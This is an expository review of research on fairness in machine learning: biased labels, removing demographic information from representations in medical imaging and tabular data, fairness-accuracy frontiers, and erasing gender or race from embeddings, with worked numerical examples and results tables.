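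Adriaensen and colleagues used synthetic data to test cases where the groups' true base rates differed. The usual fairness methods wrongly pushed the gap between the groups to zero. Their method removed only the part caused by biased labels, but they had to specify how often the labels were wrong. The method was most accurate when that figure was right, and small errors in it did little harm. They suggest estimating the figure from a small sample of people with both biased and true labels, which assumes that someone can obtain the true ones.

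The biased data alone can't reveal the true base rates. Favier and colleagues prove that selection bias could have produced any pair of recorded base rates from equal true ones. Label bias is easier to rule out, but it still allows a wide range of true rates. In one of their invented datasets, 50 of 90 men and 40 of 90 women have positive labels. Label bias could have produced these figures from any shared base rate between one third and two thirds, so even an employer who was certain that men and women were equally qualified would not know how many to accept.

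For some targets, nobody can collect the true labels. Rateike and colleagues want a university to admit students by their potential, which they assume is equally distributed across groups, though they note that this assumption may not hold for every label. The university cannot observe potential, so it has to use grades, which may be biased. It can at least reduce selection bias by giving every applicant some chance of admission, so that it also sees the grades of students whom a strict rule would have rejected.

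## The view that removal pays only when deployment differs from training

The fair models that did better on corrected labels had all been trained on one kind of data and tested on another. Jones and colleagues, who work on medical imaging, argue that removing group information can improve predictions only when the two kinds of data differ. If a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on, any group information it relies on will still be useful, so removing that information leaves the predictions unchanged or makes them worse.

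The claim by Jones and colleagues is about accuracy, so an organization that wants demographic parity for its own sake may still have a reason to remove group information. But many medical studies have removed it in the hope of better diagnoses, and Jones and colleagues set out to explain why several benchmarks found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

### Effective and harmless

They divide the data X into disease features, X_D, which the disease produces, and group features, X_A, which reflect the patient's group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the lesion and X_A the color of the surrounding skin. The data are unbiased if X_A does not help predict the label once X_D is known.

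Jones and colleagues also assume that ordinary training produces a representation Z containing everything in X that helps predict Y, and nothing else. They then define two properties that removal should have:

- Removal is effective if the ordinary Z contains information about the group in the training data and the fair Z contains none.
- Removal is harmless if the fair Z contains as much information about the label in the test data as X does.

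In symbols:

effective: I(A; ordinary Z) > I(A; fair Z) = 0 in the training data

harmless: I(Y; fair Z) = I(Y; X) in the test data

If removal is effective, the ordinary model must contain group information. Since that model keeps only what helps predict the label, the group features must improve the prediction beyond what the disease features allow. The training data are therefore biased.

Now suppose that removal is harmless. A fair Z can't use the group features, because they reveal the group, so it depends on the disease features alone. The information in X about the label has two parts:

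I(Y; X) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_A given X_D)

The fair Z contains at most the first part, so it can match X only if the second part is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased. If training and test data share a distribution, the training data can't be biased while the test data are unbiased, so removal can't be both effective and harmless.

"Harmless" is a strict condition because harm is measured in bits, not errors. In the earlier example of strong and weak records, a model given only the record loses 0.047 bits compared with one given both the record and the person's sex. Removal therefore isn't harmless, even though both models shortlist the same people. The theorem rules out a gain from removal, but it doesn't guarantee a loss of accuracy.

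### Three sources of bias

Jones and colleagues identify three basic ways group features can become predictive of the label. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example of each.

The same disease may look different in different groups. If hospitals in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than hospitals elsewhere, their patients' scans show a more advanced stage. A model that can infer a patient's region can account for this difference.

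The disease may also be more common in one group. Unequal access to health care can link race to disease in the data, and a model that recognizes a patient's race can then use it to interpret an ambiguous scan.

Or the labels may follow different rules. Suppose a language model derives the labels from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another. A diagnostic model that recognizes the patients whose reports were in the first language will learn to repeat the mistakes.

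Jones and colleagues assume that all three are unfair and absent from the setting in which the model should perform well. They add that an expert has to check this in each case. Breast cancer, for example, affects far more women than men everywhere, and a model that had to ignore this would make worse predictions in any hospital.

As with biased labels, the training data alone can't show whether removal will help. If hospital records show a disease twice as often in men as in women, removing sex throws away useful information if the difference is real, but might correct an error if doctors have missed half of the women's cases. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Every method for reducing bias relies on assumptions about what caused the differences between groups, and on an ethical judgment about which differences to keep.

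### The experiments on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested removal on five datasets of medical images, each with a yes-or-no disease label. Together, the datasets give eleven pairs of dataset and protected attribute. For each pair, the table shows how well a classifier could predict the group from the image, according to Jones and Glocker.

| Images | Dataset | AUROC for predicting the group |
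|---|---|---|
| Retina | PAPILA | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
| Skin | HAM10000 | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type 0.89 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

They treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each. Every version altered the data for half of the sick patients in one group (women, non-white patients, older patients or patients with darker skin). The first version blurred these patients' images to change how the disease looked, the second deleted the patients to change how common it was, and the third marked them as healthy to change the labeling.

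They then compared ordinary training, an adversarial method that removes all group information, and the class-conditional method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, which removes only the group information that the label doesn't explain. With eleven pairs, four versions of the data, three methods and five random seeds, this took 660 training runs. They never altered the test images.

When the training images were also unaltered, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven pairs. Accuracy fell most where the group was hardest to predict from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint group features may be entangled with disease features, so that trying to remove the group features damages the disease features.

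These results agree with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the losses. If the original data were unbiased, as the study assumes, an ordinary model would contain no group information to remove. The losses must come from bias already in the original data, or from a training method that discarded more information than necessary.

Removing group information sometimes helped when the training data were biased and the test data were not. It helped most when the disease looked different in the two groups, raising accuracy for the disadvantaged group if the images strongly revealed group membership. It helped little when the groups differed in how common the disease was or how it was labeled. When the images revealed little about the group, removal did not help under any kind of bias and substantially lowered accuracy for both groups.

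### Why it matters how well an image reveals the group

The chance of a positive label, given an image, is an average over the groups the patient might belong to:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, man) × P(man | X) + P(Y | X, woman) × P(woman | X)

Suppose an image shows a disease unmistakably, half of the sick patients are women, and the labels record a quarter of the sick women as healthy. If the image reveals the patient's sex, the best prediction from these labels is a 100% chance of disease for a sick man and 75% for a sick woman. If it doesn't, the best prediction is 87.5% for both. The men's correct labels then dilute the errors in the women's labels, so the biased dataset does less damage.

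Jones and Glocker report an experiment of this kind on the same eleven pairs. For each pair, they trained ten models on clean labels and ten on data in which a random quarter of the sick patients in one group were labeled healthy. In the five pairs where the AUROC for predicting the group from the images was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. In pairs above 0.9, the mislabeled group lost more accuracy the higher this AUROC was.

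*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studies mammograms grouped by scanner manufacturer, among other attributes. Mislabeling one group's images changed the features a model learned, mainly for that group. The model's measured performance on a group also depended on whether the researchers set the decision threshold with clean or biased labels, and the difference varied with the group's size and how easily a model could recognize it.

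This explains why removal can help when images reveal the group strongly, because there is a harmful shortcut to remove. When images reveal the group only weakly, ordinary training already avoids most of the damage, so removal brings only side effects.

By the same reasoning, removal should have worked against mislabeling in the 660 runs. Half of the sick patients in one group were falsely labeled, so a model that recognized the group would give even a clear case in it only a 50% chance of disease, while a model that didn't would give 75% if the groups were of equal size. Yet removal helped little, perhaps because the adversarial method didn't find a representation that hides the group while keeping the information about disease.

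All six pairs with an AUROC above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas. The type of image or the size of the dataset could also explain part of the pattern across the eleven pairs.

The biases were artificial as well. Blur appeared only on images of sick patients in one group, so it was a sign of both the disease and the group. An adversary can detect blur, and a network can diagnose the disease without it. If doctors catch a disease later in one group, that group's images may differ in ways that are much harder to separate from the disease. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that injected bias is unlikely to match real bias. They also point out that a better test is hard to arrange because it needs an unbiased dataset, and anyone who had one could train on it and would not need removal.

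### When disease features reveal the group

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that disease features can be cleanly separated from group features. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that true signs of disease also carry information about the group whenever the disease is more common in one group than in the other.

Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have a lung disease, and that a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. The shadow depends only on the disease, but it appears on the X-rays of 56 men and 44 women, so a patient with a shadow is more likely to be a man.

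A model that diagnoses everyone with a shadow makes 40 errors on the 200 patients. If the shadow is its only input, the model must ignore it to make diagnoses independent of sex, just as the recruiter had to ignore records that stated only who was qualified, and it then makes 100 errors. If the model is also given each patient's sex, it can diagnose 50 men and 50 women and make only about 49 errors. That is still more than 40, because removal discards information about the disease.

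A Z that depends only on disease features, as in the proof by Jones and colleagues, may therefore not be fair until it loses some of those features too. Their first step also fails when disease features determine the label exactly and the disease is more common among men. The data still count as unbiased under their definition, but an ordinary model that outputs the correct diagnosis contains information about sex.

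However, the conclusion holds without the division. Suppose a fair Z is harmless, meaning it contains all the information in X about the label. Each patient's chance of a positive label can then be calculated from Z alone. Since Z is independent of the group, so are these chances. An ordinary model that kept only these chances would contain no group information, so removal would have no effect.

This version still assumes that an ordinary model keeps only the information needed for its task. Jones and colleagues accept that a model might keep more if it is poorly fitted or has too little training data. Removal could then improve accuracy by restricting what the model can learn, though they doubt that this matters much for large models and datasets.

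Real models keep more information than the task requires. Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary models with models that made Z independent of the group, either overall or among people with the same label. To widen the gap in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them, in both the training and test data. The table shows the AUROC for predicting the label.

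| Data | Ordinary | Independent overall | Independent given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Chest X-ray, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Neither kind of removal raised the AUROC on any task, as the futility result predicts. But conditional removal lowered it by at most 0.03 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks. On the X-rays, a probe could predict sex from the ordinary representation with an AUROC of 0.98. Conditional removal reduced this to about 0.6 while the diagnoses stayed almost as good, so most of the information about sex was unnecessary for diagnosis.

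Overall removal reduced accuracy substantially on the five tabular datasets but only slightly on the X-rays. One reason may be that it was less complete on the X-rays, where a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC above 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from incomplete removal.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also found a benefit without any change between training and test data. They edited the embeddings of chest X-rays so that a linear classifier could no longer easily read sex, race or age from them. Before the edit, the diagnostic classifier using BiomedCLIP embeddings wrongly called sick patients healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. The edit cut this difference to 5.4 points and lowered the AUROC for diagnosis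 by about 0.02. With a second embedding model, RAD-DINO, the difference fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and the AUROC fell by about 0.01. Both results are compatible with the theorem because the diagnoses became more even between age groups without becoming more accurate, so removal can still be useful on familiar data to someone who wants fairness as well as accuracy.

### When the base rates change

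Removal doesn't always help when deployment differs from training. Suppose a hospital trains a model while a disease is equally common among men and women, and the disease later becomes more common among men. The disease features were independent of sex during training, but now more men than women have them, so a representation that contained no information about sex now contains some, although the model hasn't changed.

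Parikh and colleagues prove that conditional removal is more stable. If sick men and sick women had the same distribution of Z before the change, they still have it afterwards, as long as the disease looks the same within each group as it did before. The same is true of healthy men and women.

They tested this on tabular data by training models on groups with equal base rates and then making the base rates differ more in the test data. Under overall removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under conditional removal, the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as one would expect from a model that follows the true base rates, while the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

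Jones and colleagues did not find the same advantage in their 660 runs. When they repeated their analysis with class-conditional removal, the results followed the same pattern as before, with little benefit when one group's sick patients were missing from the training data. Damage to disease features therefore can't be the only reason removal failed there. However, Jones and colleagues measured accuracy, while Parikh and colleagues tested whether a fairness criterion still holds.

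### Removing a learned shortcut

Removal is most likely to help when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The result then depends on which feature researchers remove. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays more accurately in one sex than in the other. Other researchers had tried and failed to fix this by rebalancing the data by sex and by altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes. The disparity came from chest drains and heart monitor wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which appeared at different rates in men and women. On test data balanced for these devices, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

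Alloula and colleagues built a controlled version of this problem with pacemakers and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it matched for only half of patients, so it was useless for predicting the diagnosis. An ordinary model was 89.8% accurate on data like the training data and 65.9% on the test data.

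They made similar versions of three other datasets, which contained handwritten digits, faces and online comments, and tried four remedies on each, including class-conditional removal. In every dataset, one attribute was the shortcut, like the pacemaker, and another only affected how often the shortcut worked, like sex. Among the remedies that changed the model, using the shortcut as the group generally gave the best results. Using the other attribute consistently did harm, and with class-conditional removal it lowered the AUROC by up to 0.14, on the digits.

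This is a problem for anyone who starts from an observed disparity. If a hospital finds that its model is less accurate for women, the model may be relying on a shortcut other than sex that happens to differ between men and women. Removing information about sex, the natural response, would then leave the shortcut in place and could still damage the features the model uses to detect disease.

### Tests at other hospitals

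In all these experiments, the researchers created the difference between training and test data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used real differences between hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together). Some models used ordinary training, and the rest used one of five alternatives, including adversarial removal of all group information and a class-conditional version. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often a model missed disease.

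Models that were fair in Boston were often unfair elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other sites. For example, a model that Yang and colleagues trained on the Californian images wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate on those images. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and by only 0.8 for men.

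Yang and colleagues took the model with the smallest gap in Boston from each method and compared these models' gaps at the other sites, across 42 combinations of test dataset, task and grouping. The models with adversarial removal of all group information had the smallest gaps on average. Choosing the model whose representation encoded the least information about the group also led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the model that was fairest in Boston.

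This is the most realistic evidence that removal helps when deployment differs from training. But removal narrowed the gap between groups, whereas Jones and colleagues looked for higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues left out models whose AUROC in Boston fell too far below that of the best ordinary model, so the comparison covers only cases in which removal lowered AUROC there only slightly. They also found that the models with smaller gaps in Boston often gave less reliable probabilities for some groups than for others.

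A smaller study of skin lesions, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. It varied the share of men in the training data from none to all and tested every model on equal numbers of men and women. Adversarially removing information about sex gave about the same overall accuracy as ordinary training. But when most of the training images came from men, and a remedy was most needed, removal only slightly reduced how much better the models did on men. In a second experiment, with age as the group, the models did best on younger patients whatever the age mix in training, and removal didn't change this.

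The models' performance and the pattern of differences between groups both changed noticeably when the models were tested, without retraining, on smartphone photographs from Brazil and magnified skin images from Italy. New hospitals differ from those in the training data in their cameras, patients and diseases, and removing sex or age from a representation addresses only part of this difference.

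## How much of the measured loss is unavoidable

Removing group information lowered accuracy in many of these experiments, but each experiment shows only how much accuracy one training method lost. If the loss comes mostly from the method rather than the task, a better method could avoid most of it and be just as fair. Otherwise, any equally fair method would lose about as much.

For the employer whose records gave each applicant a 90%, 60%, 40% or 10% chance of being qualified, the most accurate classifier makes 32 errors on average on the 200 applicants, and the best one that satisfies demographic parity makes 40. If a network trained against an adversary satisfies parity but makes 50 errors, it makes 18 more than the most accurate classifier. Eight of these are unavoidable under parity, and the other 10 are due to the training method.

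In practice, the employer sees only the 50 errors and perhaps the errors of an ordinary network. Separating the unavoidable part of the loss from the avoidable part requires an estimate of the frontier, which is the best accuracy attainable at each level of fairness.

### Two frontiers

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two frontiers. The label-space frontier depends only on how the label Y and the group A are distributed, and is the best trade-off anyone could achieve if they already knew every label. The data-space frontier also depends on the input data X, because a real model has to predict the label from X.

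For the employer, the two frontiers under demographic parity look like this:

| Permitted parity gap | Fewest errors if the labels are known | Fewest errors from the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 32 |

The middle column follows from Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, Δ minus the parity gap. In the last column, each reversed decision about an applicant with a 60% or 40% chance narrows the gap by one percentage point and adds 0.2 errors. (The employer here knows each applicant's sex. Dehdashtian and colleagues' data-space frontier assumes a model that sees only X, so it knows the group only as far as X reveals it.)

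The two curves divide all combinations of accuracy and fairness into three regions. A model with no parity gap and 50 errors is in the possible region, and the employer could improve it with better training. No model using these records could satisfy parity with 30 errors, but a model using more informative records might. Dehdashtian and colleagues call this region "possible with extra data". Parity with 15 errors is impossible whatever the records contain.

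A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so the label-space frontier stays at 100% accuracy at every level of fairness. Any loss must therefore come from the limits of the input X or from poor training.

### Estimating the frontiers

Nobody knows the true distribution of real data, so Dehdashtian and colleagues built an estimator, U-FaTE. A neural network first turns X into a list of features. A second component, the fair encoder, turns the features into Z. Together they try to maximise

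(1 − λ) × dependence between Z and Y − λ × dependence between Z and A

The weight λ sets the importance of fairness, from 0 (none) to almost 1. The measure of dependence compares Z with a large family of functions of the other variable, so it detects both curved and straight-line relationships. For equalized odds, the estimator measures the dependence on A among people with the same label.

For a fixed set of features, the best encoder has an exact solution, computed from eigenvectors without an adversary. The feature network has no such solution, so the estimator alternates between solving for the encoder and improving the network in small gradient steps. A classifier then learns to predict Y from the finished Z. Repeating this for many values of λ traces out the data-space frontier. To estimate the label-space frontier, the model also receives Y and A as inputs.

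The exact solution covers only the encoder, so the whole procedure is not guaranteed to find the best representation. The procedure also maximises a measure of dependence as a stand-in for accuracy. Dehdashtian and colleagues accept that their estimated frontiers probably fall short of the best attainable results. However, they estimated the frontiers from all the samples in each dataset, with none held out for testing, and a model usually scores higher on the data it was trained on. These errors have opposite effects, so an estimated frontier could be too low or too high.

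### Results on images

In one task, they predicted a person's sex from a photograph in the FairFace collection, with seven racial groups as A. They compared the estimated frontiers with three methods for learning fair representations. ARL uses an adversary, FairHSIC penalises a statistical measure of dependence, and OptNet-ARL replaces part of the adversarial training with an exact solution. The gaps are in percentage points.

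| | Accuracy, trained for equalized odds | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy, trained for parity | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 91.6% | 3.0 | 92.5% | 6.1 |
| FairHSIC | 93.4% | 2.1 | 91.4% | 5.9 |
| OptNet-ARL | 93.4% | 2.3 | 93.3% | 5.8 |
| Data-space estimate | 97.9% | 1.1 | 94.4% | 3.1 |
| Label-space estimate | 100% | 0 | 100% | 3.1 |

Under equalized odds, the data-space estimate is at least 4.5 points more accurate than any of the three methods, and also fairer. If the estimate is right, at least 4.5 points of each method's accuracy loss are avoidable. Under parity, the three methods are 1 to 3 points less accurate than the estimate, and their parity gaps are almost twice as large. Even a perfect predictor has a parity gap of about 3 points here, presumably because the share of women differs slightly between the racial groups.

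The experiments also covered the CelebA photographs and census records from Washington State, where the target was employment and the protected attribute was age. The results of adversarial training varied more between runs than those of the other methods. This variation can't be part of the unavoidable loss, because the frontier is the same for every run.

On these two datasets, the inputs limited accuracy much more than the labels did. Under equalized odds, the label-space frontier stayed near 100%, while the data-space estimate was about 20 points lower with a loose fairness requirement and about 40 points lower with a strict one. By this estimate, tightening the requirement lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and none of that loss came from a conflict between the labels and equalized odds.

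Dehdashtian and colleagues then plotted about 1,000 existing image models on the same charts. More than 900 were supervised models, trained on labelled images, and a simple classifier predicted the target from their features. More than 100 were CLIP models, which match images with text and can classify a photograph without training on the task.

On CelebA, the task was to predict whether a person has high cheekbones, and the groups were young women, young men, older women and older men. The CLIP models were inaccurate and far from the frontier, perhaps because their training data seldom mentioned cheekbones. The best supervised models reached the data-space estimate, but only at its unfair end, with equalized-odds gaps above 11 points and parity gaps above 20. According to the estimate, these models are as accurate as possible at their level of fairness, and making them fairer would reduce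 their accuracy. Models below the frontier could become both fairer and more accurate.

On FairFace, some of the supervised models did better than the data-space estimate. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from more images than the estimator had, which would put them in the region that is possible with extra data. But the models classify the same photographs, and extra training doesn't change the information a photograph contains about a person. So if they beat the estimate, the estimate was below the true frontier for those photographs. One likely reason is that the estimator extracted features with only the first two blocks of a small image network.

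### A test for wasteful representations

In 2022, Zhao and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require training another model. It compares a representation with mixtures of two extremes: the label, which leaks I(A;Y) bits about the group, and the three-valued representation, which loses Δ·H(A) bits about the label.

A representation is suboptimal if

I(A;Z) / I(A;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (Δ·H(A)) > 1

The first fraction is the representation's leak divided by the leak from the label itself. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the label divided by the loss of the best fair representation. The two fractions add up to exactly 1 for each extreme and for every mixture of the extremes. If they add up to more than 1 for a representation, some mixture improves on its leak or its loss without making the other worse.

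Zhao and colleagues measured four representations of the census records. The last column is the total that follows from their figures.

| Representation | Bits kept about income | Bits leaked about sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from logistic regression | 0.170 | 0.103 | 6.3 |
| Linear features | 0.171 | 0.109 | 6.5 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 | 5.8 |
| Neural network with adversary | 0.202 | 0.068 | 5.2 |

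The network with an adversary leaks 1.8 times as much group information as the label itself (0.068 / 0.037). Of the 0.805 bits of entropy in income, 0.603 bits remain, which is 3.4 times the loss of 0.18 bits. The two ratios add up to 5.2. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four representations are strictly suboptimal.

This conclusion assumes the noiseless case. The employer's strong and weak records show how it can fail when there is noise. If the record is the only input and Z is the whole record, no other representation can keep more information, and Z leaks nothing about sex. But 80% of people with strong records and 20% of those with weak ones are qualified, so 0.72 bits of uncertainty about qualification remain. Dividing by Δ·H(A), which is 0.20, gives a total of 3.6, so the test wrongly classifies Z as suboptimal.

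The same happens whenever the data leave more than Δ·H(A) bits of uncertainty about the label. That threshold is only 0.18 bits for the census records, and the ordinary network leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty, so most of the total of 5.2 may reflect how hard income is to predict rather than avoidable loss.

Comparing the four representations with each other avoids this problem. The ordinary network keeps more information about income and leaks less about sex than either logistic regression or the linear features, so those two are certainly worse than they need to be.

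Adversarial training does better than throwing away data at random. Replacing the ordinary network's Z with "unknown" for a random 26% of people cuts the leak to 0.068 bits, the same as adversarial training does, but it keeps only 0.160 bits about income instead of the 0.202 kept by adversarial training.

When the label was the law students' grade average, an ordinary network's representation Z explained 0.022 of the variance in grades and 0.012 of the variance in sex (in absolute units). With an adversary, the figures were 0.018 and 0.010. Replacing the ordinary network's Z with "unknown" for a random sixth of the students would give almost exactly the same result.

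### Computing the frontier directly

The data-space frontier can also be calculated without training a fair representation. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) does this with two simplifications and proves that they do not change the frontier.

Two people in the same group with the same chance of a positive label are interchangeable, however different their records are, so this number can replace everything in X. Each value of Z needs to combine at most one kind of man with one kind of woman, because if a value combines several kinds of men, splitting it in two leaves fairness unchanged and never reduces accuracy.

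What remains is a matching problem. For the employer, under exact parity, the best matching is:

| Value of Z | Men | Women | Average chance of being qualified | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 with a 90% chance | 30 with a 90% chance | 90% | 6 |
| 2 | 20 with a 90% chance | 20 with a 40% chance | 65% | 14 |
| 3 | 20 with a 60% chance | 20 with a 10% chance | 35% | 14 |
| 4 | 30 with a 10% chance | 30 with a 10% chance | 10% | 6 |

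Each value is equally common among men and women, so Z is independent of sex. The employer shortlists everyone with value 1 or 2, 50 men and 50 women, and makes 40 errors on average. This is the same minimum as for the best fair classifier. If some gap is allowed, the numbers of men and women with each value may differ, and a computer searches for the best numbers.

With real data, Kozdoba and colleagues train an ordinary classifier for each group and adjust its scores to match how often the label is positive. They then sort people into bins by score and solve the matching problem for the bins. The search can in theory stop short of the best solution. They saw no sign of this, and they note that slower algorithms can guarantee finding it.

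The result is an estimate of the best accuracy attainable from the classifiers' scores, so a better classifier could raise it. The method covers only two groups, but it works with measures such as cross-entropy, whereas Xian and colleagues' barycenter formula for classification applies only to the error rate.

Kozdoba and colleagues compared their estimated frontier with five methods for learning fair representations, using health records and recent census data from California and the whole United States. At almost every level of fairness, the methods were no more accurate than the estimated frontier. The few exceptions must be due to chance or to errors in the estimate, because no method can beat the true frontier.

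In tests on the older Adult census records, the COMPAS records and a set of law school records, two common methods for training fair classifiers were considerably less accurate than the computed frontier at the same parity gap. One of them adjusts a finished model's decisions separately for each group, so such adjustments can also fall short of the frontier. Some of that shortfall may come from the finished model's scores, however, because the frontier was computed with a different model.

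### Adjusting a finished model's decisions

For a single yes-or-no decision, removing group information from the representation Z need not reduce accuracy more than constraining one classifier does. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same fairness-accuracy frontier under demographic parity, even when some gap between groups is allowed. The choice between them therefore depends on which gets closer to that frontier in practice and what each requires.

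Adjusting decisions is much simpler. The employer keeps the ordinary model and gives each sex its own cut-off score. With cut-offs of 75% for men and 25% for women, the employer shortlists 50 of each and makes 40 errors, the minimum. The employer does not have to retrain the model or balance it against an adversary, and can quickly change the cut-offs to permit a larger gap.

Xian and colleagues tested their version of this method on the Adult records, a newer census dataset of 1.6 million people, crime statistics for American communities, and short biographies used to predict people's occupations. With enough data, the method controlled the parity gap almost exactly. It also balanced accuracy and parity better than FairProjection, another method that adjusts a finished model, especially with many possible labels. They did not compare it with removing group information from a representation,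 so their results don't show which approach causes less avoidable loss of accuracy.

Some disparity remained in the harder tasks, such as predicting five income brackets for five racial groups. Xian and colleagues suspect this happened because the smaller groups had too few people. In their guarantee, the main source of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people in a group, so halving that error takes four times as many people.

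Cruz and Hardt (2024) made a broader comparison in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, evaluating thousands of models on several tabular datasets with equalized odds as the criterion. Adjusting an accurate model's decisions by group matched or beat every other method they could test. They argue that earlier studies had often compared methods that started from different underlying models or enforced fairness to different degrees, so a method could look better simply because it started from a more accurate model. On this evidence, someone who can adjust decisions by group can avoid much of the accuracy loss that other methods incur on tabular data.

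But separate cut-offs require the decision-maker to know each person's group at decision time. A lender that isn't allowed to use gender can't apply them, and neither can a hospital that doesn't record race. A representation may need the group only during training, after which the model computes Z from X alone.

This can add many errors if X reveals little about the group, as it did for the recruiter whose records showed only who was qualified. She made 80 extra errors under parity when she didn't know the applicants' sex, and no training method could have avoided them because the frontier is lower without group information. A model that doesn't use the group can therefore seem to lose accuracy unnecessarily when compared with one that does, even if it has reached the best accuracy it can.

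Cut-offs also make only one classifier fair, whereas a representation that is independent of the group ensures parity for every classifier built on it alone. Requiring that independence may reduce accuracy on later tasks, which these frontiers don't measure because each concerns a single label. The employer's four-valued Z is the best possible for predicting who is qualified, but it might be useless for predicting who will stay for a year. A representation meant for many tasks has to keep more information from X while remaining independent of the group.

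## Erasing gender and race from existing embeddings

Concept erasure hides sex or race by editing a trained model's embeddings without retraining it. The original embedding serves as the data X and the edited one as the representation Z. A hospital might edit its embeddings before sharing them, or an employer might do so before training a screening model on them. As with removal during training, the edit can also destroy information about the label Y.

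### Linear erasure

The simplest methods compare the average embedding of each group. Suppose each of the employer's embeddings consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for unqualified ones, and the second is 1 for men and 0 for women. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, the men's average is (0.6, 1) and the women's is (0.4, 0).

The averages differ by (0.2, 1). Most of the difference is in the second number, but some is in the first, because more of the men are qualified. Linear erasure removes this direction, so that two points separated only along it become the same point. What remains is one number, the first minus 0.2 times the second:

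| | Applicants | Original embedding | After linear erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 60 | (1, 1) | 0.8 |
| Unqualified men | 40 | (0, 1) | −0.2 |
| Qualified women | 40 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Unqualified women | 60 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.4. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that when the averages are equal, a linear predictor of a person's group can't achieve a lower average loss than one that gives everyone the same forecast. A linear predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They study LEACE, a standard method that makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit, and approximately for new data.

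Other kinds of predictor can still recover the group. In the example, a decision tree could identify sex perfectly by learning that 0.8 and −0.2 belong to men and the other two values to women. When He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs, linear classifiers could barely predict the erased attributes in new photographs (an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55), but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

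Linear erasure doesn't reduce accuracy in this example, since a cut-off of 0.5 still separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones. It can reduce accuracy a lot if the embedding contains only a weak sign of sex. Suppose the second number is 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women, regardless of qualification. The averages then differ by (0.2, 0.2), and erasure leaves only the first number minus the second. Qualified applicants whose second number is 1 and unqualified applicants whose second number is 0 all end up at zero. There are 52 of each, so a classifier that made no errors before now makes 52. These errors occur because the edit removes a small difference between men and women in the first number by subtracting the whole second number, which is mostly noise.

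### Nonlinear erasure

Nonlinear erasure tries to give Z the same distribution in every group, so that no predictor can recover the group from it. This usually reduces accuracy more than linear erasure does. In the first example, Zhao and Gordon's theorem implies that any classifier built on such a Z makes at least 20 errors on the 200 applicants, whereas linear erasure led to none.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present LEOPARD, which keeps a chosen number of directions in the embedding, those in which the groups' distributions match most closely, and discards the rest. Keeping fewer directions hides more group information. A "cascaded" version first makes the groups' averages equal, as in linear erasure.

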